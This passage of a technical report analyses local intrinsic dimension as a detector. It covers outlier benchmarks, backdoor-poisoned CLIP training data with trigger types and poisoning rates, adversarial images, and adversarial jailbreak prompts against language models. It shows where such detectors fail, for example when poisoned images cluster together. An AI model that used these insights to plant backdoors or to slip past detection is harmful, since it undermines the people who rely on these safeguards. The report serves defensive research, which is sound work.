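On 393 real datasets, DAO had the best average rank, and its lead tended to be larger where the LID estimates varied more from point to point, though the relationship is weak. The correlation between the variation in LID and DAO's lead was 0.34 for its lead over SLOF, 0.23 over LOF and 0.14 over the k-distance. Squared, these correlations mean that the variation in LID accounts for about 12% of the differences between datasets in DAO's lead over SLOF, and only 2% for its lead over the k-distance.

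The 393 real datasets are also less varied than they seem, since 350 come from one repository. Anderberg and colleagues judged each detector at whichever k from 5 to 100 gave it the highest AUC. Nobody could choose k this way in practice, because it requires knowing which points are outliers. DAO also has a setting for the number of neighbours used to estimate LID, so its best result may have been picked from more combinations.

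The experiments are good evidence for taking dimension into account, but they don't show that outliers have high dimension, because DAO scores each point using only its neighbours' LID estimates.

### Poisoned training images

The study of backdoors in CLIP by Huang and colleagues does include plain LID. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a mark, called a trigger, to a few training images and gives them captions naming a chosen object, here a banana. A model trained on these images then tends to classify any image with the trigger as a banana. Poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training data can be enough for the attack to work.

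Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on 2.3 million captioned images from the web, including the poisoned ones. They then took the model's representation of each training image and measured its distances to a random batch of 2,048 other images and their captions. They computed LID, the k-distance, SLOF and DAO from the same representations, using the 16 nearest neighbours (k = 16) for all four scores.

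The table gives the AUC in percent for a model that uses the ResNet-50 network for images.

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | LID | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white patch | 0.01% | 99.29 | 99.75 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
| Patch, original captions kept | 0.07% | 88.23 | 96.75 | 97.10 | 97.06 |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 61.07 | 99.51 | 99.61 | 99.62 |
| Grid-shaped distortion | 0.1% | 57.07 | 99.82 | 99.85 | 99.85 |
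| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 54.94 | 99.82 | 99.88 | 99.88 |
| Repeating pattern | 0.1% | 54.03 | 99.67 | 99.69 | 99.69 |
| Optimised trigger | 0.1% | 43.04 | 99.85 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 94.87 | 99.59 | 99.66 | 99.67 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 97.11 | 98.50 | 98.74 | 98.76 |
| One image with many false captions | 0.01% | 80.60 | 99.96 | 99.96 | 99.96 |

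LID averages 73.0% across these attacks, and the other three scores average more than 99%. With a different network, the vision transformer ViT-B-16, LID averages 52.9%, hardly better than guessing, while the k-distance averages 92.5%, SLOF 92.4% and DAO 91.5%. Huang and colleagues also repeated nine of the attacks on each of two other image collections. Across all 38 comparisons, LID beat the k-distance only twice, by 1.1 points or less.

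Correcting for dimension didn't help either. DAO and SLOF performed almost identically with ResNet-50, and DAO was slightly worse on average with the vision transformer. One reason may be that DAO's exponents are noisy, since an LID estimate from 16 neighbours has a random error of about 25%. For the faint overlaid picture on the vision transformer, the AUC was 99.68% for the k-distance, 88.43% for SLOF, 84.50% for DAO and 12.92% for LID. The distance to the neighbours was the useful signal for this attack, and taking ratios lost part of it.

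### How similar anomalies lower the estimate

An AUC of 12.92% means that poisoned images usually had *lower* LID estimates than clean ones. Huang and colleagues found that this depends on how many images are poisoned. The table shows their results for the patch trigger on ResNet-50 and the expected number of other poisoned images in a random batch.

| Share of data poisoned | Other poisoned images in the batch | LID | k-distance | SLOF |
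|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.29 | 99.75 | 99.86 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 69.82 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 5% | 102 | 0.01 | 100.00 | 99.87 |
| 10% | 205 | 1.18 | 95.39 | 63.00 |

When 0.01% of the data are poisoned, LID is an almost perfect detector. When 1% are poisoned, it is almost perfectly wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a poisoned image is far from all the clean images, and that its 16 nearest neighbours are clean and lie at distances spread evenly from 0.9 to 1. Because these distances are nearly equal, the LID estimate is high, at about 19. If two of the 16 neighbours are instead other poisoned images at a distance of 0.1, the estimate falls to 3.0, but the k-distance is still 1. The LID estimate then no longer shows that the image is far from the clean data, although that distance hasn't changed.

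The attack that uses one image with many false captions is a good check on this explanation. All its poisoned images are identical, so a second copy in the batch lies at a distance of almost zero and pulls the LID estimate towards zero. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, a poisoned image has another copy in its batch of 2,048 about 18.5% of the time. If LID ranked the poisoned images with a copy in the batch below all the clean images, and the other poisoned images above them, its AUC would be 81.5%. The reported AUCs are 80.6% and 79.0% for the two networks, and 80.7% and 81.8% on the other two image collections.

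The explanation also fits the attacks with three triggers, where LID did well despite a poisoning rate of 0.1%. If the triggers are equally common, a poisoned image's batch contains on average only 0.7 other images with the same trigger.

This can't be the full explanation at higher poisoning rates, though. When 5% of the data are poisoned, the batch contains about 100 other poisoned images, so all 16 of a poisoned image's neighbours could be poisoned too. Yet the k-distance separates poisoned from clean images perfectly. The poisoned images therefore seem to form a group that is sparser than the clean data and has a lower LID.

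At a poisoning rate of 10%, SLOF fell to 63% because a poisoned image's neighbours were mostly poisoned too, so comparing it with them did little to expose it. Raising k to 256, more than the expected number of poisoned images in the batch, restored SLOF to 99.99% and the k-distance to 100%. But LID fell to 0.00%, because a poisoned image then had both close and distant neighbours, and such widely spread distances give a low LID estimate.

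Repeated images also occur without an attacker. When Huang and colleagues ranked the original dataset by DAO, the top images included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" and pictures of a birthday cake that all had the same caption. That caption appeared 798 times and acted as an accidental backdoor. An LID detector could easily miss such images because they have close copies in the data.

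The poisoned images in these data have sparse neighbourhoods by the other measures, but their LID estimates can be high or low depending on how many similar images are nearby. An LID detector is therefore not equivalent to a density test on these data. It works best here when each anomaly is alone, with all its neighbours far away at similar distances.

Adversarial detectors usually avoid this problem by measuring distances only to normal images. Ma and colleagues' good results therefore don't conflict with the failure on poisoned data, where anomalies are mixed into the comparison images. A detector that used unfiltered data for comparison would be exposed to the same problem.

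### Adversarial images with the distances kept separate

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper introduced multiLID in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*. It gives a classifier the log distance ratio for each neighbour instead of the average of these ratios. They tested it on six attacks, including the FGM and Opt attacks from the 2018 tests. For each attack, they trained the classifier on 1,600 normal and 1,600 attacked images and tested it on 400 images. As in 2018, they took 20 neighbours from a minibatch of 100 normal images.

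The table shows some of the AUC figures, in percent. Both methods use the same layers, and the classifier is a logistic regression in every column.

| Attack | LID, CIFAR-10 | LID, ImageNet | multiLID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 99.5 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| BIM | 96.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| AutoAttack | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 94.7 | 60.3 | 99.8 |
| Opt | 91.2 | 62.0 | 99.9 |

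PGD is similar to BIM, and AutoAttack combines four attacks. DeepFool, like Opt, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. On ImageNet, the average of the log ratios was little help in detecting these two attacks, but the separate ratios detected them almost perfectly. Replacing logistic regression with a random forest, which is more flexible, raised multiLID to 100% everywhere, but most of the gain was already present with logistic regression.

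The average therefore discards useful information, but probably not information about dimension. If the neighbours evenly filled a patch of some dimension m, the average log ratio would contain all the information about m in their distances, as Levina and Bickel's formula shows, so the separate ratios within one layer would add nothing. The gain suggests that the distances around normal and attacked images differ in some way that a change of dimension can't describe.

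For example, an input above a plane at 0.9 of its k-distance has an LID estimate of 19.7. With 20 neighbours, the nearest typically lies at 0.91 of the k-distance, compared with about 0.84 in an evenly filled patch of 19.7 dimensions. The averages are the same, but a classifier given each ratio can distinguish the two cases. The multiLID results are therefore evidence against extra directions as a complete explanation. They are compatible with either an off-manifold position or a gap in the data, since the growth rate changes with radius in both cases.

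Part of the gain could also come from the way the code selects neighbours. In a plot of FGM images, Lorenz and colleagues show that normal images have noticeably higher values than attacked ones for the nearest neighbours. An attack that moved the image away from its neighbours would produce this pattern, but so would the code released by Ma, which can drop the nearest genuine neighbour of an attacked image but never that of a normal one. Lorenz and colleagues thank the 2018 team for the code. If they kept its way of choosing neighbours, the first log ratio alone could give an AUC of about 74% in a single layer even if all the images had the same LID, compared with about 67% for the average. Leaving the source images out of the minibatch would show how much this matters.

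They also report that far fewer neighbours would be enough for high accuracy, suggesting three in one place and ten in another. An LID estimate from three neighbours has a random error of more than 50%, so a detector that works with so few can hardly depend on measuring dimension accurately.

### Attacks that reverse the detector

Nearly perfect scores in these tests come from training and testing on the same attack. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't claim to have solved the problem of detecting adversarial images. They also trained the detectors on one attack and tested them on another.

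On ImageNet, a detector using plain LID with logistic regression and trained on DeepFool had an AUC of 1.0% on BIM, 0.3% on PGD and 0.0% on AutoAttack. It rated almost every image from these attacks as more normal than the normal images, even though a detector trained on any one of the three recognised that attack perfectly. Training on Opt gave almost the same results.

If all adversarial images had higher LID estimates in every layer, a detector trained on one attack would not rank images from another attack in the opposite order, so different attacks must change the pattern of estimates across layers in different ways. Lu and colleagues' earlier finding that training on several confidence settings weakened the detector also supports this.

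A random forest transferred better, but not reliably. On ImageNet, for instance, one trained on FGM had an AUC of 35.0% on AutoAttack.

### Distance and density baselines for images

Lorenz and colleagues also compare LID on CIFAR-10 with kernel density (KD), which Ma and colleagues had used as a baseline, and with the Mahalanobis distance, a standard baseline since 2018. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation lies from a class's average. It gives more weight to directions in which the class varies little, so it resembles a density test for Gaussian clusters.

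With layers chosen as in a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues, LID did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on all four attacks, by at least nine points on both reported measures. With a better choice of layers, LID matched or beat the Mahalanobis distance on two attacks and still did worse on the other two. The choice of layers therefore made about as much difference as the choice of score, so changing the layers for only one method can easily determine which one does better.

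Yang and colleagues found that KD and LID scored within about three points of each other on three of the four attacks, with LID clearly ahead on the fourth. LID's advantage was much smaller than in most of the 2018 tests.

None of these comparisons includes the k-distance, so they can't show whether LID or multiLID detects anything that ordinary neighbour distances would miss. The fairest test would give the same classifier the 20 distances at the same layers, instead of their ratios. Dimension wouldn't be needed to explain the detection if the classifier did equally well, whereas better results with the ratios would show that the relative spacing of the neighbours is useful in itself. The result is hard to predict because distance can fail too. In the tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues described earlier, the mean distance to the ten nearest clean images detected some attacks almost perfectly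 but was smaller than normal for others.

### Adversarial prompts

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also applies LID to text, using it to detect adversarial prompts, which are written to make a language model give harmful answers. Its tests used 1,200 harmless prompts from four datasets and 1,319 adversarial ones from four others.

They first tried estimating LID for each word, using the other words in the prompt as its neighbours. Earlier work had used word-level estimates to judge whether a model's answers were truthful. The method failed on prompts because the average estimate was around 10 for most datasets, both harmless and adversarial. A word's nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles. The average distance to a word's five nearest neighbours was also similar for both kinds of prompt, so a distance test on single words would probably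 have failed too.

To estimate LID for whole prompts, they then trained a small network to tell which of the four harmless datasets a prompt came from, and used its representation of each prompt just before the final output. This estimate, which they call PromptLID, averaged 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. A classifier that combined PromptLID with two measures of how sharply the meaning changes from word to word was right 99.2% of the time.

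PromptLID uses the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours, μ, and the distance to the k-th, w. The usual estimator of this type is μ / (w − μ). For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, it gives 2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67, close to the 1.69 from the logarithmic formula. The paper's definition also multiplies this by k. If the experiments used that version, 19.5 and 3.5 are k times too large as estimates of dimension, but their ratio is unaffected.

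Gaps between clusters could explain the difference more simply than extra dimensions. The network learned to sort prompts into four harmless groups, so harmless prompts should form four clusters. A prompt unlike any of them could land in a gap, where its distances to the clusters would be similar. A harmless prompt from a fifth dataset might also land there. Including such prompts would show whether PromptLID responds to attacks or just to unfamiliar text.

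The tests in other languages have a similar weakness. The classifier was right 99.3% of the time on adversarial prompts in nine languages, but the harmless prompts came from the same four English datasets. Detecting that a prompt was not in English could have given the same result.

Yung and colleagues also tried replacing the final classifier with LOF or an isolation forest, neither of which needs examples of attacks, and still got about 90% accuracy. But they applied LOF to PromptLID and the two word-level measures, not to the prompt representations, so this does not compare LID with a density ratio. Their main results don't include that comparison or one with the k-distance. The k-distance would be easy to add because it is already one of the two numbers in the formula for PromptLID.

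## How can the causes be told apart for a given input?

A single LID estimate does not identify its cause, because extra directions, an off-manifold position and a sparse neighbourhood can all produce the same number. But they affect the estimate differently as the ball of neighbours shrinks, and each can also be measured more directly.

### More data with k fixed

Suppose an input lies 0.1 above an evenly filled plane, and we estimate LID from its 20 nearest neighbours. Another input lies in the plane, at the centre of a patch of radius 0.1 where the data are a tenth as dense as outside. The table shows the estimates without random error, calculated for this report.

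| Data points per unit area | LID estimate, 0.1 above the plane | LID estimate, centre of the sparse patch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 2.0 |

With 100 points per unit area, the two inputs look the same. With 1,000, both estimates are higher, so a rise alone doesn't show that an input is off the manifold. The difference becomes clear only at 10,000, when the ball around the input in the patch no longer reaches the denser data and that input's estimate returns to 2. The raised input's estimate keeps rising, growing roughly tenfold with each further tenfold increase in data. An input on an evenly filled five-dimensional manifold would get about 5 regardless of the number of points, so at 1,000 points it couldn't be told apart from the input in the patch.

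Discarding data allows the same comparison in the other direction when collecting a hundred times more is impractical, as it usually is. Raising k works better because it reaches a similar radius with less random error. A ball with 200 neighbours at 10,000 points per unit area has about the same radius as one with 20 neighbours at 1,000 points per unit area, but its estimate has a random error of 7% instead of 22%. Neither method shows what happens at radii smaller than the full dataset can resolve.

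The test is also less informative in high dimensions. For an input off a 20-dimensional manifold, ten times as much data shrinks the neighbourhood's radius within the manifold by only 11% and raises the estimate by at most about 26%. With 20 neighbours, that increase is hard to distinguish from random error.

### Measurement noise

Real data do not lie exactly on a manifold. If noise of width σ spreads them around a d-dimensional manifold, the growth rate is about d at radii well above σ and the full ambient dimension D at radii well below it. For example, suppose the data evenly fill a long, straight band in a plane. At an input on the centre line, the growth rate is 2 until the radius reaches half the band's width. It falls to 1.09 at twice that radius and to 1.01 at five times that radius.

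*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* gives an example with 1,000 points along a sine curve and vertical noise of width 0.025. Estimating the dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours gives about 2. As the method enlarges the neighbourhoods, the estimate approaches 1, the dimension of the curve.

With many coordinates, "well above the noise" means far above σ. Noise of width σ in each of 3,072 coordinates has a total length of about 55σ, and the noise in two images separates them by about 78σ on top of any real difference. By the off-manifold formula, an ordinary noisy image therefore gets roughly the same estimate as a clean image at a height of 78σ above the manifold. If σ is one step on the usual brightness scale, that height is 0.31, close to the 0.37 that the Opt attack moves a CIFAR-10 image.

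With noisy data, the balls shrink as the dataset grows until they lie within the noise, and the estimate then tends to D for every input. The estimate above the plane would therefore not rise forever. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux warn that a larger sample does not necessarily help with noisy data. Larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise but make curvature matter more. In their experiments, the amount of curvature had no effect on the estimates without noise, but as noise increased, the estimates got worse faster on the more curved manifolds.

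### Reading the curve over many radii

Many combinations of dimension, height and density can produce the same growth rate at one radius. Plotting the growth rate over many radii rules some of them out. As in the earlier examples, the curve is flat on an evenly filled manifold, rises and then falls around a sparse patch, and falls steadily towards the manifold's dimension m when the input is off the manifold.

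The off-manifold curve even contains enough information to recover both m and δ. Turning the formula upside down gives

1 / ID(r) = 1/m − δ² / (m r²),

which is a straight line when plotted against 1/r². Suppose the growth rate is 2.67 at a radius of 0.2 and 2.13 at 0.4. The inverses are 0.375 and 0.469, and the line through them reaches 0.5 at 1/r² = 0, so m = 2. It reaches zero at 1/r² = 100, which means that δ = 0.1.

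In practice the growth rates are noisy, and the fit cannot distinguish an input above a plane from one in an empty hole within the plane. Noise in many coordinates also produces nearly the same curve. The curve can therefore show that there is a gap around the input and its width, but identifying the type of gap requires the neighbours' directions.

People already use such curves to choose k for whole datasets. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) looks for a range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimate is stable. For the activations of several language models, the best size was about 32 neighbours. But those curves average over many inputs, and the curve for a single input is much rougher.

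### Measuring directions, position and sparsity separately

**Directions.** Local principal component analysis (local PCA) finds the directions in which an input's neighbours vary. It subtracts the neighbours' mean position, finds the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. If the neighbours evenly fill an m-dimensional ball of radius s, the variance is s²/(m + 2) in each of m directions and zero in the rest. Moving the input does not change this result as long as its neighbours stay the same. Variation must be measured from the neighbours' mean, because measuring it from the input would make the input's distance from the data manifold look like another direction.

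With noise and curvature, the remaining variances are not zero. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the variances drop clearly after the real directions only if the neighbours' distances are larger than the noise and small compared with the curvature. *LatentGandr* (2026) describes a version that repeats the analysis at many radii. As the radius grows, the spread along real directions tends to grow, while the spread along noise directions typically shrinks. In the paper's example with 100 coordinates, nine directions are real, one comes from curvature and 90 are noise.

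**Distance from the fitted plane.** The mean and the main directions define a flat surface that approximates the manifold near the input. The input's distance from this surface, called the residual, estimates its distance from the manifold. For the input above the plane, the residual is 0.1 at every sample size, while the LID estimate goes from 2.9 to 65. Noise gives ordinary inputs a residual too, so a residual suggests that an input is off the manifold only if it is larger than theirs. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) reports reliable estimates of the noise level from the directions of least variation in several small neighbourhoods.

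**Sparsity.** SLOF, described earlier, divides an input's k-distance by those of its neighbours. Height also increases this ratio, but we can use the residual to correct for that. If the input's k-distance is r_k and its residual is e, then √(r_k² − e²) is the radius of its neighbourhood within the surface. Dividing this radius by the neighbours' k-distances gives a ratio that reflects only sparsity.

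The next table gives all three measures for the earlier examples, using 20 neighbours and, for the plane, 1,000 points per unit area. The values were again calculated for this report, without accounting for random error.

| Input | LID estimate | Directions among neighbours | Residual | SLOF | SLOF after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 above a plane | 8.8 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Centre of the sparse patch | 5.1 | 2 | 0 | about 1.3 | about 1.3 |
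| On a five-dimensional manifold | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ratio for the patch is only about 1.3, even though the density differs by a factor of ten, because the balls around the neighbours also lie partly in the patch.

### A procedure, and where it fails

These measurements can be combined as follows.

1. Choose a set of normal data for comparison, and remove exact copies and the image from which the suspect input was made. Set aside a few hundred other normal inputs and take every measurement on them as well, to find out what is usual.
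2. Compute the LID estimate over a wide range of k. Keep the neighbourhoods smaller than a typical cluster, and look for a range in which the normal inputs' estimates are stable.
3. In that range, use local PCA to count the directions in which the suspect's neighbours vary. An unusually high count is evidence of extra directions.
4. Measure the residual. An unusually large one is evidence of an off-manifold position.
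5. Compute the corrected k-distance ratio. A value well above the usual range is evidence of a sparse neighbourhood.

More than one result may be unusual, since an input can be both off the manifold and near a sparse part of it. If no result is unusual, a high LID estimate may be due to chance or curvature.

The limit on k in step 2 matters because too large a k can hide an input's isolation. In the earlier idealised example of a softmax layer, an adversarial example lay midway between two tight clusters of ten normal images each. With k = 20, its k-distance is 0.71, but its neighbours' k-distances are 1.41 because their 20 nearest images include some from other clusters. The ratio is about 0.5, so the input looks *less* isolated than normal images. With k = 5, the neighbours' k-distances are 0.01 and the ratio is about 71. Local PCA finds one direction, the line between the clusters. The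 input lies on that line, so its residual is zero and the procedure correctly attributes the high estimate to a gap.

Local PCA needs more neighbours than there are directions. Twenty neighbours vary in at most 19 directions, so with k = 20 local PCA cannot distinguish a 30-dimensional neighbourhood from a 60-dimensional one. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tested the method with 200 neighbours on flat 900-dimensional data. The average error was 891, so the method found only about nine directions. Kamkari and colleagues had an average error of only 0.01 on a flat mixture of 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, but 219 on 900-dimensional data.

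The residual is unreliable when the manifold bends within the neighbourhood. An input exactly on a sphere of radius 1 has a residual of about 0.06 if its k-distance is 0.5. Choosing too few directions has a similar effect, because ordinary variation then counts as distance from the surface. These errors are probably serious for photographs in pixel space. If a photograph is 5.5 from its neighbours, a surface fitted to 20 of them is likely to leave a residual of several units, and a displacement of 0.37 would hardly change it. The residual should work better in a late layer, where the data have fewer dimensions and the attack moves the input further relative to its neighbours.

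In high dimensions, the k-distance ratio varies little by chance, but real differences in density also change it little. On a 20-dimensional manifold, a tenfold difference in density changes the k-distance by only 12%. An error in the residual can easily be larger than that, so the correction may make a neighbourhood look sparse when it isn't, or hide real sparsity.

### Using a generative model instead of neighbours

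Generative models learn from the whole dataset, so they might estimate the local shape of the data even where an input has too few neighbours. FLIPD, described earlier, does this with a diffusion model. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) proves that, with a perfectly trained model, FLIPD's estimate tends to the true dimension as the noise level σ shrinks, even on curved manifolds. The proof requires the input to be on the manifold, at a point where the density is positive and continuous.

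*Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* contains an exact formula that also holds at other inputs. Give each data point a weight exp(−distance²/(2σ²)), so that points much further from the input than σ count for little compared with the nearest ones. The value that FLIPD would return, if the model had learned the noisy dataset perfectly, is

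(total variance of the weighted data + squared distance from the input to their mean) / σ².

For an input at height δ above a flat, evenly filled manifold of dimension m, the weighted data form a Gaussian cloud of width σ around the nearest point on the manifold. Their total variance is mσ² and their mean is δ from the input, so the estimate is m + δ²/σ². (This formula is derived here.) For an input 0.1 above a plane, the estimate is 3 at σ = 0.1, 6 at σ = 0.05 and 102 at σ = 0.01. An ideal diffusion model therefore has the same problem as nearest neighbours, and reducing σ makes it worse.

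However, the formula keeps the two contributions separate. If the squared distance to the mean is large, the input lies to one side of the data. If the input is midway between two tight clusters, each a distance a away, the mean coincides with the input and the variance term is a²/σ². If the data actually vary in more directions, the variance is about σ² in each of them. The score, which points towards denser data, gives the distance to the mean, and its rate of change gives the variance. A diffusion model already computes both terms, so reporting them separately would take no extra computation.

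*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) instead estimates LID from the model's error in removing noise. The error cannot fall below the LID, because the model cannot distinguish noise along the manifold from ordinary variation and so cannot remove it. The same calculation as before gives m + δ²/σ² for an ideal model's error at an input above a flat manifold, so this estimator also mixes dimension and position.

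Osada's estimator separates them by counting the directions in which the log-density is nearly flat and excluding those in which it curves sharply. Moving an input away from a flat manifold, perpendicular to it, changes the steepness of the log-density but not its curvature, so the count should remain m. Like local PCA, this estimator measures directions, so it would not detect an input that is unusual only in its distance from the manifold.

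Osada's estimator is also less sensitive to errors in the trained model. On a curved mixture of manifolds with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, its average error was 5.2, compared with 1,241 for FLIPD. FLIPD adds up the model's small errors in thousands of directions, whereas those errors have little effect on Osada's count. FLIPD can also return negative dimensions, although the exact formula is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. Leung and colleagues conclude that the negative values come from imperfect training.

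The *Minimax Rate* paper proves that even the best method of estimating FLIPD at a given σ from n data points has an average squared error of order 1/(nσ^d). On a 20-dimensional manifold (d = 20), halving σ requires about a million times as much data for the same accuracy. The estimates also depend on the network. Kamkari and colleagues got average estimates of about 130 for MNIST digits with a simple fully connected network, but their method of choosing σ failed with the more powerful networks that generate images well. The estimates still ranked images by complexity, so comparing inputs is safer than interpreting the values as counts of directions.

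### Simple images with low estimates

The formula for an ideal model gives a high value to any input far from the training data, but a trained model can give a low one. In their study of unfamiliar images, Kamkari and colleagues found that models trained on pictures of clothing gave digits low estimates and high density. These models wrongly place a narrow ridge of density around the digits, and the ridge extends in only a few directions.

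One estimator uses a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns random noise into data by a reversible transformation. The estimator counts the directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. This count can't exceed the ambient dimension, however far the input is from the training data. It describes the surface the model has learned, which may include places where there are no data.

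A nearest-neighbour estimator would probably give the opposite result for such a digit, a high LID, because all its neighbours would be clothing images at similar distances. Kamkari and colleagues do not use neighbour-based estimators on unfamiliar images, because there is no nearby training data from which to estimate a dimension.

The low LID values help detect unfamiliar images. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, density alone gave an AUC of 6.3% for recognising house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar. Requiring both high density and high LID for an image to count as familiar raised the AUC to 93.6%. For photographs of celebrities, it rose less, from 39.1% to 65.5%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires examples of the unfamiliar images.

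### Memorised images

An image that a model has memorised can also have a low LID. If a model can only reproduce a training image exactly, it cannot vary the image in any direction, so the image's LID under the model is zero. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, distinguish two cases. The model may have learned fewer dimensions than the true distribution has at that point, which is overfitting, or the true distribution may have few dimensions there. Memorisation can also be partial, as when a model copies an image's layout but varies its colours. *Losing dimensions* (2024) describes memorisation as gradual, with a model losing the most prominent kinds of variation first and then the finer ones, until it produces near copies.

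Sparse data around a point can lower a diffusion model's LID estimate and raise an estimate based on neighbour distances. Ross and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 100 points, most of them on a circle. One point on the circle happened to be isolated. The model generated near copies of this point, and its LID estimate there was about 0, although the circle has dimension 1. An estimate from neighbour distances would probably be too high. For example, if the two nearest points on each side were at distances of 1 and 1.1, the four neighbours would give an estimate of 21.

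They found low estimates for memorised images in models trained on CIFAR-10 and in Stable Diffusion, a large image generator. Some non-memorised images also got low estimates because they were simple, with plain backgrounds and little texture. Osada controlled for this by comparing memorised CIFAR-10 images with non-memorised ones that compress to similar file sizes, and still separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.87%.

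Repeated training images are harder to classify. Ross and colleagues argue that if exact copies of an image keep occurring in a dataset, the data distribution has dimension zero at that image, so even a perfect model should have a low LID there. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) treats the copies as a bias in data collection rather than a property of the images. The estimate is low on either view, so a detector that flags only high values would miss the image.
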